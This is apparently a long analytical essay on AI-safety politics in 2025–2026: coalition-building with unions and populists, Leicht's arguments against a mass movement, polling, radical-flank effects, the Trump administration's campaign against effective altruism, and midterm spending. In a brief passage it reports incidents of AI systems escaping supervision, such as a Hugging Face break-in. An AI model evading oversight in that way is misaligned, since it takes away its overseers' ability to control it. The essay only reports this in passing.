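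The norm against blocking a rival's aims gives the least guidance here, because it makes an exception for catastrophic risk and safety advocates believe that publishing some models qualifies. Developers who think the risk is small will see the exception as an excuse. Safety advocates could make it more credible by stating in advance which test results would lead them to support a release, and then supporting it if a model achieves those results.

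Safety advocates came closest to accepting checks on their own influence in SB 1047, which would have given the open-source community a single seat on the regulator's board. The bill was vetoed, and SB 53 created no such board.

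## Would a broad coalition weaken the safety agenda?

SB 53 became law in California after safety advocates gave up several of the demands in SB 1047. Critics of a broad coalition expect each new partner to ask for more concessions like these, until the alliance campaigns only for popular causes and nobody in it is working to prevent extinction. Leicht made the most detailed case for this view in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. At the time, several safety organizations were trying to turn public unease about AI into a political force, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

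### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues that organizers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the technology companies, because arguments about losing control of AI have not drawn mass protests. He thinks those people, however sincere, would be poorly suited to advancing safety policy.

A broad coalition could make it harder for safety advocates to change their demands, which they often need to do. The best rule depends on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to train models compared with running them. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending a demand that Leicht considers unworkable. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but volunteers who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Leicht's example is the campaign for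 Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not transfer their support to another. UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did badly in the years after the referendum.

The British example is weaker than it looks, because Nigel Farage, who had led UKIP, later built a new party on many of the same grievances. Movements can find new demands, but they base them on what their members are angry about, and Leicht wants demands based on the technical evidence.

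Leicht also argues that a safety movement could not tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show that they are pursuing the same goal. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might do harm. If protests persuade a company to stop releasing its most capable model, the company may keep using the model internally, where outsiders can't examine it.

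This objection is slightly weaker than when he wrote, because after the Hugging Face break-in campaigners could count incidents in which AI systems escape supervision. The count would be a crude guide, since it would rise as companies used more agents and reported incidents more honestly, but a movement could track it.

His third worry is capture by neighboring causes. Leaders who can't give their members a useful safety task will lose them to leaders with easier tasks, such as opposing large companies, fighting bias or protecting the environment. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* found early signs of this in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in spring 2026. The bill would ban new data centers until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices.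 It defines neither "safe" nor "effective". Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition and wondered whether they would survive once Sanders handed the movement to Ocasio-Cortez. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* explains why the bill's main remedy might not help much with catastrophic risk. Companies that can't build in one state will build in another, or abroad if Congress bans construction nationwide. Engineers can also make models more capable by improving the algorithms, without new data centers. A movement could therefore win its most popular demand without much reducing the danger that concerns safety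 advocates.

### Does organized support look fake?

Leicht's last argument is that safety funding could make public anger less credible. He thinks politicians treat angry callers as a sample of the electorate. Five thousand callers don't decide an election, but they suggest that many other voters feel the same way. If a journalist discovers that a safety donor recruited and trained the callers, the calls no longer indicate what other voters think, and politicians may start to ignore people who would have called anyway. Leicht wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to major safety donors.

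Events since then have mostly supported him about the accusation. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that groups worried about rogue AI were recruiting online video-makers, some of whom usually covered romance novels or tech tips, and coaching them at an event in Berkeley. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article for conservative readers, called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a popular uprising. "Censorship vehicle" is abuse, but the group started at the Center for AI Safety, which made it easier to believe that effective altruists were behind it.

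People who accuse AI safety advocates of running a paid campaign may have interests of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the talk about such a campaign, which had persuaded several politicians and even the White House. He conceded that many well-funded groups really were trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public. Companies that want no regulation would have a motive to make the accusation even if safety donors did not fund a mass movement, because donors also fund research institutes and lobbyists. Avoiding a movement would remove some of the evidence for the accusation, but people would probably still make it.

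### Narrow groups and second causes

Leicht would prefer a variety of small organizations, each speaking for people with a stake of their own, such as artists who care about copyright or workers who care about automation. His model is Encode, the youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047. He credits it with using its standing as a voice for young people to support legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Small groups like this are harder to capture because they promise less, and if one says something foolish, it doesn't embarrass every safety organization.

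Encode is an awkward model of a group with a single narrow issue, however, because it sounds more like a small, broad coalition. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that in very uncertain situations "if you do everything, you will win", and she was proud of Encode's part in passing frontier AI laws in California and New York.

Funding also creates a problem for Leicht's plan. Suppose a safety donor pays for an artists' group because its copyright campaign would slow AI companies down. The donor has helped a real constituency if the artists know the motive and would have campaigned anyway. But if the donor founded the group and hid the motive, a reporter who found out would have a better story about manufactured support than any openly organized safety march could provide. The narrow groups would have to publish their donors, and the donors would have to accept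 that an artists' group may settle with the companies over royalties and stop campaigning.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related argument about individual advocates. It describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will start to question how real the threat is if she has time to post about them. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing or treaties, from "hobby" politics, such as an advocate's views on immigration or the Middle East, which make the whole movement less credible to people who disagree.

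The essay uses climate change as a warning, since the issue became partisan even though campaigners talked about saving the planet for everyone's children. It blames fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing hobby, and activists who reinforced that image by commenting on every fashionable cause. It therefore recommends that safety organizations stay out of unrelated issues, that prominent advocates keep their other causes private, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

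The essay's rule is sensible for a researcher tempted to argue about housing on X, but it doesn't settle what to do about coalitions. Safety advocates would back a workplace rule in a joint bill with a union to win votes for something they need, so the rule is neither their mission nor their hobby. One reader thought that avoiding the left had already done damage, because people who feared AI joined AI companies as "enablers" when they might have opposed them from outside. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and so disagrees with the basic premise. Another reader pointed out that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, split almost evenly over climate action, so even climate has not divided every country along party lines.

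### Experts without voters

The opposing view is that safety advocates have too little power to be so careful. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) appeared in April, after a San Francisco march against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men with obscure signs. The article argues that years of private meetings among researchers, executives and officials left a gap in public debate, which industry lobbyists and populist politicians then filled.

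Alex McCoy, then head of the left coalition at Humans First, called Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will write AI laws with or without safety advocates, and that organized groups will shape those laws. If safety advocates refuse to take part, their concerns "will be left out". He wanted them to ally with people already hurt or frightened by AI, because those people will fight hardest. In his account, lost jobs, surveillance and data centers are symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that a few billionaires and executives can concentrate enormous power without anyone to restrain them, and safety advocates fear a later stage of the same problem.

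John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, shares their fear but thinks they have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines recruiting an Ohio family. The father dislikes the AI rules at his office, a company is building a data center behind the local school, and the parents don't know what their teenager does on ChatGPT. Sherman would start with whichever of these bothers them, then move on to the experts who say AI could kill everybody.

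Some people would plausibly follow him, since someone who already distrusts a company will more easily believe that it is taking reckless risks. But neither man offers evidence of how many would. A parent who gets the data center moved may be satisfied and stop coming to meetings. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training program for people making videos about AI safety, complains that the field won't act without absolute proof that something works. His complaint is fair when applied to a new kind of campaign, but an organization could at least record how many of the people it recruits over data centers later turn up to support a bill on loss of control.

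Leicht conceded to Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between people who follow AI closely and everyone else, that insiders are bad at closing it, and that he had no solution. McCoy's side has a difficulty too, because the alliance of left and right at Humans First soon fell apart.

### Is Anthropic an ally?

themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign and now advises the Guardrails Alliance, made a more ideological version of the case on LessWrong after the midterms. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* argues that the fight for AI safety is the same fight against corporate power that labor and the populist left have always led. On this view, any rule that substantially lowers the risk of catastrophe, such as a pause on frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, will also cut the AI companies' profits, so safety advocates should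 expect no help from the companies when such a rule is within reach.

The post directs this complaint mainly at Anthropic, which many safety advocates regard as the responsible company. It says that reputation may be a "hollow branding exercise", dismisses a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 as weak, and notes that since its stock market listing the company's first duty is to its profits. Others had already made the complaint. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer. In a survey of safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organization METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

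The argument about profits holds for the strongest rules but is too sweeping for the rest. An advocate can accept Anthropic's support for a law like SB 53 while assuming that this support will end when a real limit is proposed. The post also recommends laws on other harms, such as chatbots in schools or AI systems that deny people health benefits, partly because these laws would also reduce profits. But reducing companies' profits doesn't always reduce the risk of loss of control, since Anthropic could lose every school contract in the country and still train its next model on schedule.

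Safety advocates still have a practical reason to take the complaint seriously. A union official deciding whether to trust a safety group will want to know if it would support the union's bill even when the bill would hurt Anthropic. If the group's political money comes from Anthropic or its employees, a promise of support is hard to believe until the group has kept a similar promise.

### Conservative partners

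A coalition could include conservatives as well as the populist left. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser run campaigns aimed at conservatives through the Alliance for Secure AI. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas, and Randan leads the alliance's work with religious groups. Shortly before the midterms, they told Liron Shapira on his podcast *Doom Debates* that so many people wanted to help that their main problem was finding the capacity to involve them.

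Randan Steinhauser argues on religious grounds that if God made human beings in his image, believers who know about the danger have a duty to defend humanity. An evangelical can accept this without accepting any claims about corporate power, so it offers a way into the subject that the Mamdani campaign's language does not. Her husband cites Senator Josh Hawley, who co-wrote an AI Risk Evaluation Act that deals with superintelligence, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as evidence that Republicans can lead on AI safety. Shapira doubted that step-by-step laws and data center protests would bring action quickly enough. The couple answered that building the coalition is what makes regulation of superintelligence possible.

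Shapira had recently declared himself a Republican because he saw AI safety becoming a Democratic cause. A reader of Transformer had the same worry about its proposals, and argued that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't influence a right-wing administration. The reader thought populist conservatives would respond to warnings about a future in which nobody can improve their life through hard work and everyone lives on government payments, if campaigners described it in conservative terms.

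In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) thinks safety advocates overestimate this danger. Garrison argues that a partisan who adopts a popular issue benefits without harming it. President Trump retreated on tariffs and on his Minneapolis operation after intensely partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which many conservatives also dislike, right-wing accounts agreed with him while insulting him. Garrison recommends also funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and notes that corporations routinely give to both parties.

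These examples show that presidents sometimes yield to criticism from the other side, but they are only a few favorable cases, and climate policy is a counterexample. Limits on AI companies may avoid the same outcome for a while because voters in both parties already want them. Far fewer people have thought about a treaty with China, so the first politician to champion one could easily define it for the public.

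### What the public worries about

In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer, while lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. Leicht can cite this to predict what a mass movement would campaign for. His opponents can cite it to argue that safety advocates would lose nothing by joining a coalition, since the public already ranks existential risk last.

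A ranking is not enough to support either reading. A voter can rate extinction as a serious danger and still put it below four dangers that seem closer. The ranking also covers voters in general, while a movement consists of the small minority who come to meetings, and their priorities may be quite different.

Support for regulation is much broader than fear of extinction. An NBC News poll found that AI was even less popular with voters, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, Transformer reported. But 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* notes that although large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, the issue still isn't extremely important to them.

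LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reports that AI rose in importance for American voters more than any other issue in 2025, but warns that public pressure tends to make policy reactive, as politicians follow the public mood. In one poll after the midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Center for AI Safety. More voters named government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. The question also combined AI with data centers, so voters angry about their electricity bills would have answered yes too.

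The Guardrails Alliance tried to separate the two. In Holzman's *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*, Shaunna Thomas, one of the group's leaders, described its focus groups and polling with voters of both parties. Respondents objected most to data centers built specifically for AI, which suggests to Thomas that the anger is partly about who gets to make decisions about AI. That supports McCoy's account of symptoms and disease. But her organization was looking for messages that Democrats could use, and voters who resent their lack of control over AI companies do not necessarily fear that humans will lose control of AI itself.

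### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Safety advocates want a law requiring outside audits of frontier models, and unions want a law limiting how employers use AI to manage workers. Each group values its own law at 10 and the other group's at 1. Each bill has a 10% chance of passing alone, while a joint bill has a 30% chance because both groups would lobby for it.

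Suppose safety advocates and unions each value their own rule at 10 and the other group's at 1, and a separate bill for either rule has a 10% chance of passing. If the groups work apart, each can expect 0.1 × 10 from its own bill and 0.1 × 1 from the other's, or 1.1 in all. If a joint bill that keeps both rules has a 30% chance of passing, it is worth 0.3 × 11, or 3.3, to each group.

If legislators cut the audit rule from the joint bill half the time before voting on it, safety advocates can expect 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 1) = 1.8, which is still more than the 1.1 they would get apart. They lose by joining only if legislators cut the rule more than about 73% of the time.

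| | Value to safety advocates | Value to unions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bills | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Joint bill, audit rule never cut | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Joint bill, audit rule cut half the time | 1.8 | 3.15 |
| Joint bill, audit rule cut 73% of the time | 1.1 | 3.08 |
| Joint bill, audit rule always cut | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The unions risk far less. Even if legislators always cut the audit rule, the unions' expected value falls only from 3.3 to 3.0, still well above the 1.1 they would get alone. The capture Leicht fears could therefore happen without any betrayal, because even honest union partners would have little reason to use a favor to save the audit rule.

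The 73% figure may make joining look safer than it is, because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the alliance triples the chance of passing a bill. If it raises the chance only to 15%, safety advocates lose by joining once legislators cut the audit rule more than about 37% of the time. The second is that cutting the rule doesn't affect the bill's chance of passing, although legislators usually cut provisions to get a bill passed. Suppose the full bill passes 15% of the time and the bill without audits passes 45% of the time. If legislators cut the rule half the time, the joint bill still passes 30% of the time on average, but its expected value to safety advocates is only 1.05, slightly less than they would get apart.

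Safety advocates could ask the unions to promise to abandon the bill if legislators removed the audit rule. The promise would be hard to keep, because once the rule was gone the unions could expect 3.0 by continuing and only about 1.0 by going back to a separate bill. They would be more likely to keep it if they expected to need the safety groups again, for instance in a hearing where technical witnesses matter. A safety group that has already helped with a labor bill can therefore rely on the unions more than one that arrives with a joint draft.

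### The 2025 moratorium vote

The best-known success of a broad AI coalition is the Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gives most of the credit to the populist right. In his account, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced popular opposition, senators believed it was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer. He thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's campaign.

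Leicht was arguing against groups like PauseAI, so he had a reason to play down their role. But other evidence also suggests that anger at AI did not depend on safety advocates. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that autumn that local candidates in both parties had already won votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on it. The 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of who worked hardest, because a margin that wide usually means the outcome was clear before the roll call and senators who had favored the moratorium no longer had a reason to defend it.

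McCoy's side can argue from the vote that safety advocates got something they badly wanted because people with real constituencies wanted it too. The vote left California free to pass SB 53 later that year. Leicht would add that those constituencies already existed, and that senators might have dismissed them if safety donors had spent the previous year organizing the populist right. He can't test that claim, and the distinction between organized and spontaneous opposition is blurred here, since Bannon is a professional broadcaster who mobilizes his audience on purpose. But his audience had a history of caring about other issues, which a newly founded safety group would lack.

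The vote is a poor test of whether partners drop the safety agenda, because senators only had to reject the moratorium. Its opponents could each oppose it for a different reason without giving anything up. In the terms of the worked example, the bill had no audit rule to cut. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, co-executive director Amba Kak welcomed the broader alliance for AI regulation but noted that deciding what its members want is harder. "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want," she said.

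A harder test came in the summer of 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act offered stronger federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for preemption. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had helped present it. According to Leicht, the advertisements didn't discuss the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

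Leicht blames the "almost impossibly broad" alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Its child safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws for narrow safety gains, so safety groups committed to the alliance couldn't consider the trade either. He fears safety groups will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". The worked example omits this risk because it assumes that safety advocates who dislike a joint bill can always go back to their own.

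It is less clear that the groups decided as they did because of the alliance. Leicht says they also expected a better deal later, as state laws spread and voters paid more attention. He acknowledges that he liked the draft, that neither of the groups' choices was unreasonable, and that the bill probably wouldn't have passed anyway. A safety group could also sincerely prefer strong state laws to a federal promise. Still, a group that opposes a bill with safety gains should be able to explain to its members why the gains weren't enough, and advertisements about school shootings don't explain that.

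### Do radical groups help moderates?

Coalitions also have to decide what to do about their most confrontational members. Researchers who study protest call this group the "radical flank" and find that it can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue and making their demands look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by disgusting the public and discrediting everyone associated with the cause.

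Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group said it had failed to achieve its goals. But Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups gained ground and won policy changes. Energy prices were also rising sharply in Britain around then, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway, so the case is suggestive at most. Rogers also warned that violence can bring down a whole movement.

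Some safety advocates deliberately seek the first effect. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that campaigners should make a pause politically thinkable even if governments eventually choose a milder policy. Leicht accepts that research on environmental protest shows that vocal groups can help moderates, but he adds that the public must see the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety can meet this condition, because the same donors often fund both the protesters and the policy experts, and the public knows too little about the field to tell them apart.

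In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, as did most people in AI safety, but many people outside the field cheered on Instagram and Reddit. The people most likely to excuse the attack were therefore members of the wider public that a mass movement would recruit, although online jokes are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

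Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack. It argues that some people will be angry whatever safety advocates do, and that political organizing gives them a better option than arson. It also points out that decades of climate activism have not produced a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is reasonable, but climate campaigners seldom tell their followers that one company's next product may kill everyone on Earth, and a person who believes that has an unusually strong motive for violence.

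Safety organizations can keep some distance when they want to. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. Other boundaries are less clear, because Soares, who runs one of the field's oldest research organizations, spoke at the San Francisco march.

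If a radical flank helps moderates only when the public can tell the two apart, who funds the groups matters more than who speaks for them. A foundation that funds both a policy institute and a protest group gives opponents a documented link between them, even if the two never meet. Leicht advises safety donors to stay away from movement-building for that reason. A donor who disagrees could fund only one of the two and disclose that choice, so that officials who hear from the institute can check that its donor doesn't also fund the protests.

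## Did charges of arrogance and exclusion cost safety advocates politically?

In September 2026 the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The Trump administration had begun to blame warnings about AI on effective altruism. Its officials drew on others' long-standing criticism that the people behind the warnings were arrogant, closed to outsiders and dependent on rich donors.

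Ngo and others argue for cooperation largely on grounds of prudence, so it matters how much these criticisms hurt safety advocates politically. If safety advocates lost laws, votes or access to officials because of them, they have a selfish reason to behave differently. If opponents had already decided to fight regulation and used the criticisms because they were convenient, more considerate behavior would have gained little. A group's political standing includes its access to lawmakers, its reputation with officials and the public, and its success in getting laws passed. In 2026, some of these improved for safety advocates while others got worse.

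### Three charges

The charge of arrogance is that a few clever people presume to decide for everyone else. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and a Trump ally, made the strongest version of it from the right, in a post on X that ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) printed in Spanish. He compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He argued that the Leninist vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, that safety advocates claim to know the probable course of humanity, and that both conclude a small enlightened group must restrict everyone else for their own good.

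Sankar's comparison would count against almost any expert who wants a safety rule. An engineer who limits the load on a bridge also claims to know the probabilities and restricts other people for their own good, but someone can overrule the engineer. Safety advocates could therefore answer Sankar by accepting checks on their own influence, the norm they have done least to keep.

On the left, the charge of arrogance is mostly about the attempt to calculate how much good an action does. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* objects to the assumption that the good done to different people can be weighed objectively. It exempts effective altruists who have some humility about what they know, and says that they often fund worthy projects.

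The charge that safety advocates exclude other people comes mainly from the left. The unions made it before the Bletchley summit, and Lazar and Nelson made it when they asked on whose terms AI safety was being defined. Transformer lists people already affected by AI whom the safety community rarely includes, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi. Critics on the right say smaller companies are shut out. In 2024 J.D. Vance, then a senator, accused the big technology companies of overstating AI's risks to justify rules that would stifle competition, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

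Critics on the left and right complain that effective altruism's funding is elitist. The New Republic argues that the movement gives the very rich moral cover, since someone who plans to give a fortune away can describe the scramble for it as noble. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile essay for conservative readers, describes a "secular cult" with ultra-wealthy patrons. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who led AI policy for Trump before leaving that formal role, says organizations tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The charge of elitist funding is the easiest to document because donors' names are often public. The movement's membership also fits the caricature. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 69% of effective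 altruists were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left. These figures provide little evidence of what donors ask for in return.

Some critics also allege covert coordination, which is a claim about secret conduct and needs evidence of its own.

### What safety experts admitted

People in the field had conceded some of this well before the White House took an interest. *Big Picture AI Safety* presents interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked whether their community had made any big mistakes, eight said it was too insular. The only more common complaint, raised by nine, was that the field relied too much on abstract theory.

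The eight respondents meant different things by insularity. Two thought safety people had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics on the grounds that extinction was "infinitely more important" than racism, sexism or concentrated power. One of them, Adam Gleave, said the two groups usually want the same things in practice, such as independent audits and tests that a system must pass before release. Other respondents regretted that so much safety research appears only on forums such as LessWrong, where it gets less scrutiny than in a journal. Gillian Hadfield thought researchers misunderstood norms and values because they didn't consult social scientists. Two respondents said jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, put newcomers off. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that people wanted to work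 only with those who already agreed with them.

Most of them described a loss of ideas, criticism and recruits, and few mentioned a loss of political influence. Still, the interviews ended a year before the first public signs of official disfavor, so nobody was making excuses for a defeat. The interviewer chose the 17 partly for seniority and availability. Several respondents criticized MIRI, but the interviewer found nobody from MIRI to take part. The count of eight is also a minimum, because the interviewer did not raise every theme with every person and the other nine may have agreed.

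Leaders of effective altruist organizations conceded less when attacked. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by Khaleej Times in November, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret and that it could explain them better. He also pointed out that the movement still gives much more money to global health and development than to AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the donation-pledge organization Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

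Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired the movement, is blunter in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, where he recalls at first taking the Department of War's slogan for satire. He responds to it by citing an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the organizations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

All three men treat the problem as a misunderstanding. Better explanations might help with people who think effective altruists care more about shrimp than families, as a White House memo claimed that autumn. But explanations would not help with a union that already understands safety advocates and wants a say in their proposals. The experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 came closer to admitting that the community had shut people out.

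### "Safety" drops out of official language

In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, but the French hosts had already renamed theirs the AI Action Summit. Within days of Vance's speech the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

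Most of these changes are more simply explained by the election victory of Vance's party than by a judgment on safety advocates. Three days after the November 2024 election, Transformer predicted that Trump would repeal Biden's executive order on AI. It also reported that his advisers were split, with some strongly against regulation and Elon Musk very worried about the risks. The new administration's hostility was therefore not yet certain. Vance, however, had wanted less regulation and more open-weight models since at least 2024. Competition with China gave the administration another reason to build AI quickly.

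Vance is still the best example of a politician whom the charges may have influenced. In 2024 he said he opposed regulation because large companies were using fear to protect themselves, and he had praised Lina Khan, who led the Biden administration's antitrust cases against those companies. A senator with those views might have listened to a safety movement with no ties to the leading AI companies. He had grounds for suspicion, since safety advocates had helped found several of them. No one can know whether he would have opposed regulation anyway once Trump chose him as a running mate.

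The British case is less like a defeat. A Labour government renamed the institute, so American partisanship can explain the change only indirectly. Britain wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, and either wish could have made "security" the more attractive word. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and added work on crime, while the government announced that it would not focus on bias or free speech. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that its next interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. People who feared catastrophe lost a word they liked, but the institute still worked on the dangers they cared about, while ethics researchers lost its focus on bias.

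### The campaign against effective altruism

The attacks of 2026 were more personal. Singer traces them to OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying its researchers believed AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and other industry leaders supported him.

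The administration responded almost immediately. On September 15 Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that effective altruism had become a target of top administration figures that week. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". ABC Color, citing Axios, reported that a memo circulating in the White House called the movement's ideology "globalist" and cult-like. According to Forlini, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

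This sequence suggests that the demand for slower development provoked the attack, because effective altruists had been just as odd, rich and sure of themselves in the spring. Forlini attributes the administration's hostility to fears that regulation would let China get ahead and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market dependent on AI companies, neither of which concerns how safety advocates treat other people.

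Partisanship explains Trump's choice of language, which put a new dispute into a category his supporters already knew. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes his claim that people who warn about AI and people who object to data centers are the same people who had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax. That claim includes residents who object to a noisy data center near their homes, most of whom could not plausibly be called followers of an Oxford philosopher.

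Industry money alone does not explain Trump's position well. ABC Color reports that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft were trying to win over the public with a more positive account of AI, and investors opposed to regulation gave heavily to Republicans. But Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If donations alone decided Trump's position, support for a slowdown from such a large donor should have made him hesitate.

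The attacks do not seem to have turned the public against safety advocates' concerns. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The administration also soon moved toward some of what safety advocates wanted. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. Members of the effective altruism movement, which Michael had called dangerous, had long recommended such a system.

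Events probably did most to raise interest in AI safety. As early as May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* credited the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, with making AI safety more visible in Washington. Safety advocates' reputation with the White House fell sharply in September, while interest in AI safety kept rising.

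### Who spent what in the midterms

The November 3, 2026 elections were the first general elections in which groups spent heavily over AI. Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs on the safety and populist side and $27.9 million from the industry side, using federal filings up to November 6. By that count, supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by about 60%.

Other counts are much higher. NDTV Profit reports more than $63 million for Public First alone, by the group's own reckoning, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, the main industry network. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, more than Gage's later total for the whole industry side. The counts must include different things. Gage counts independent expenditures, which are payments for or against a candidate made outside the campaign's control. A network's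 own total may also include gifts to other groups, such as the $3 million that Public First gave in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener. In both Gage's totals and NDTV Profit's, the side that wanted regulation spent more, although the margin differs.

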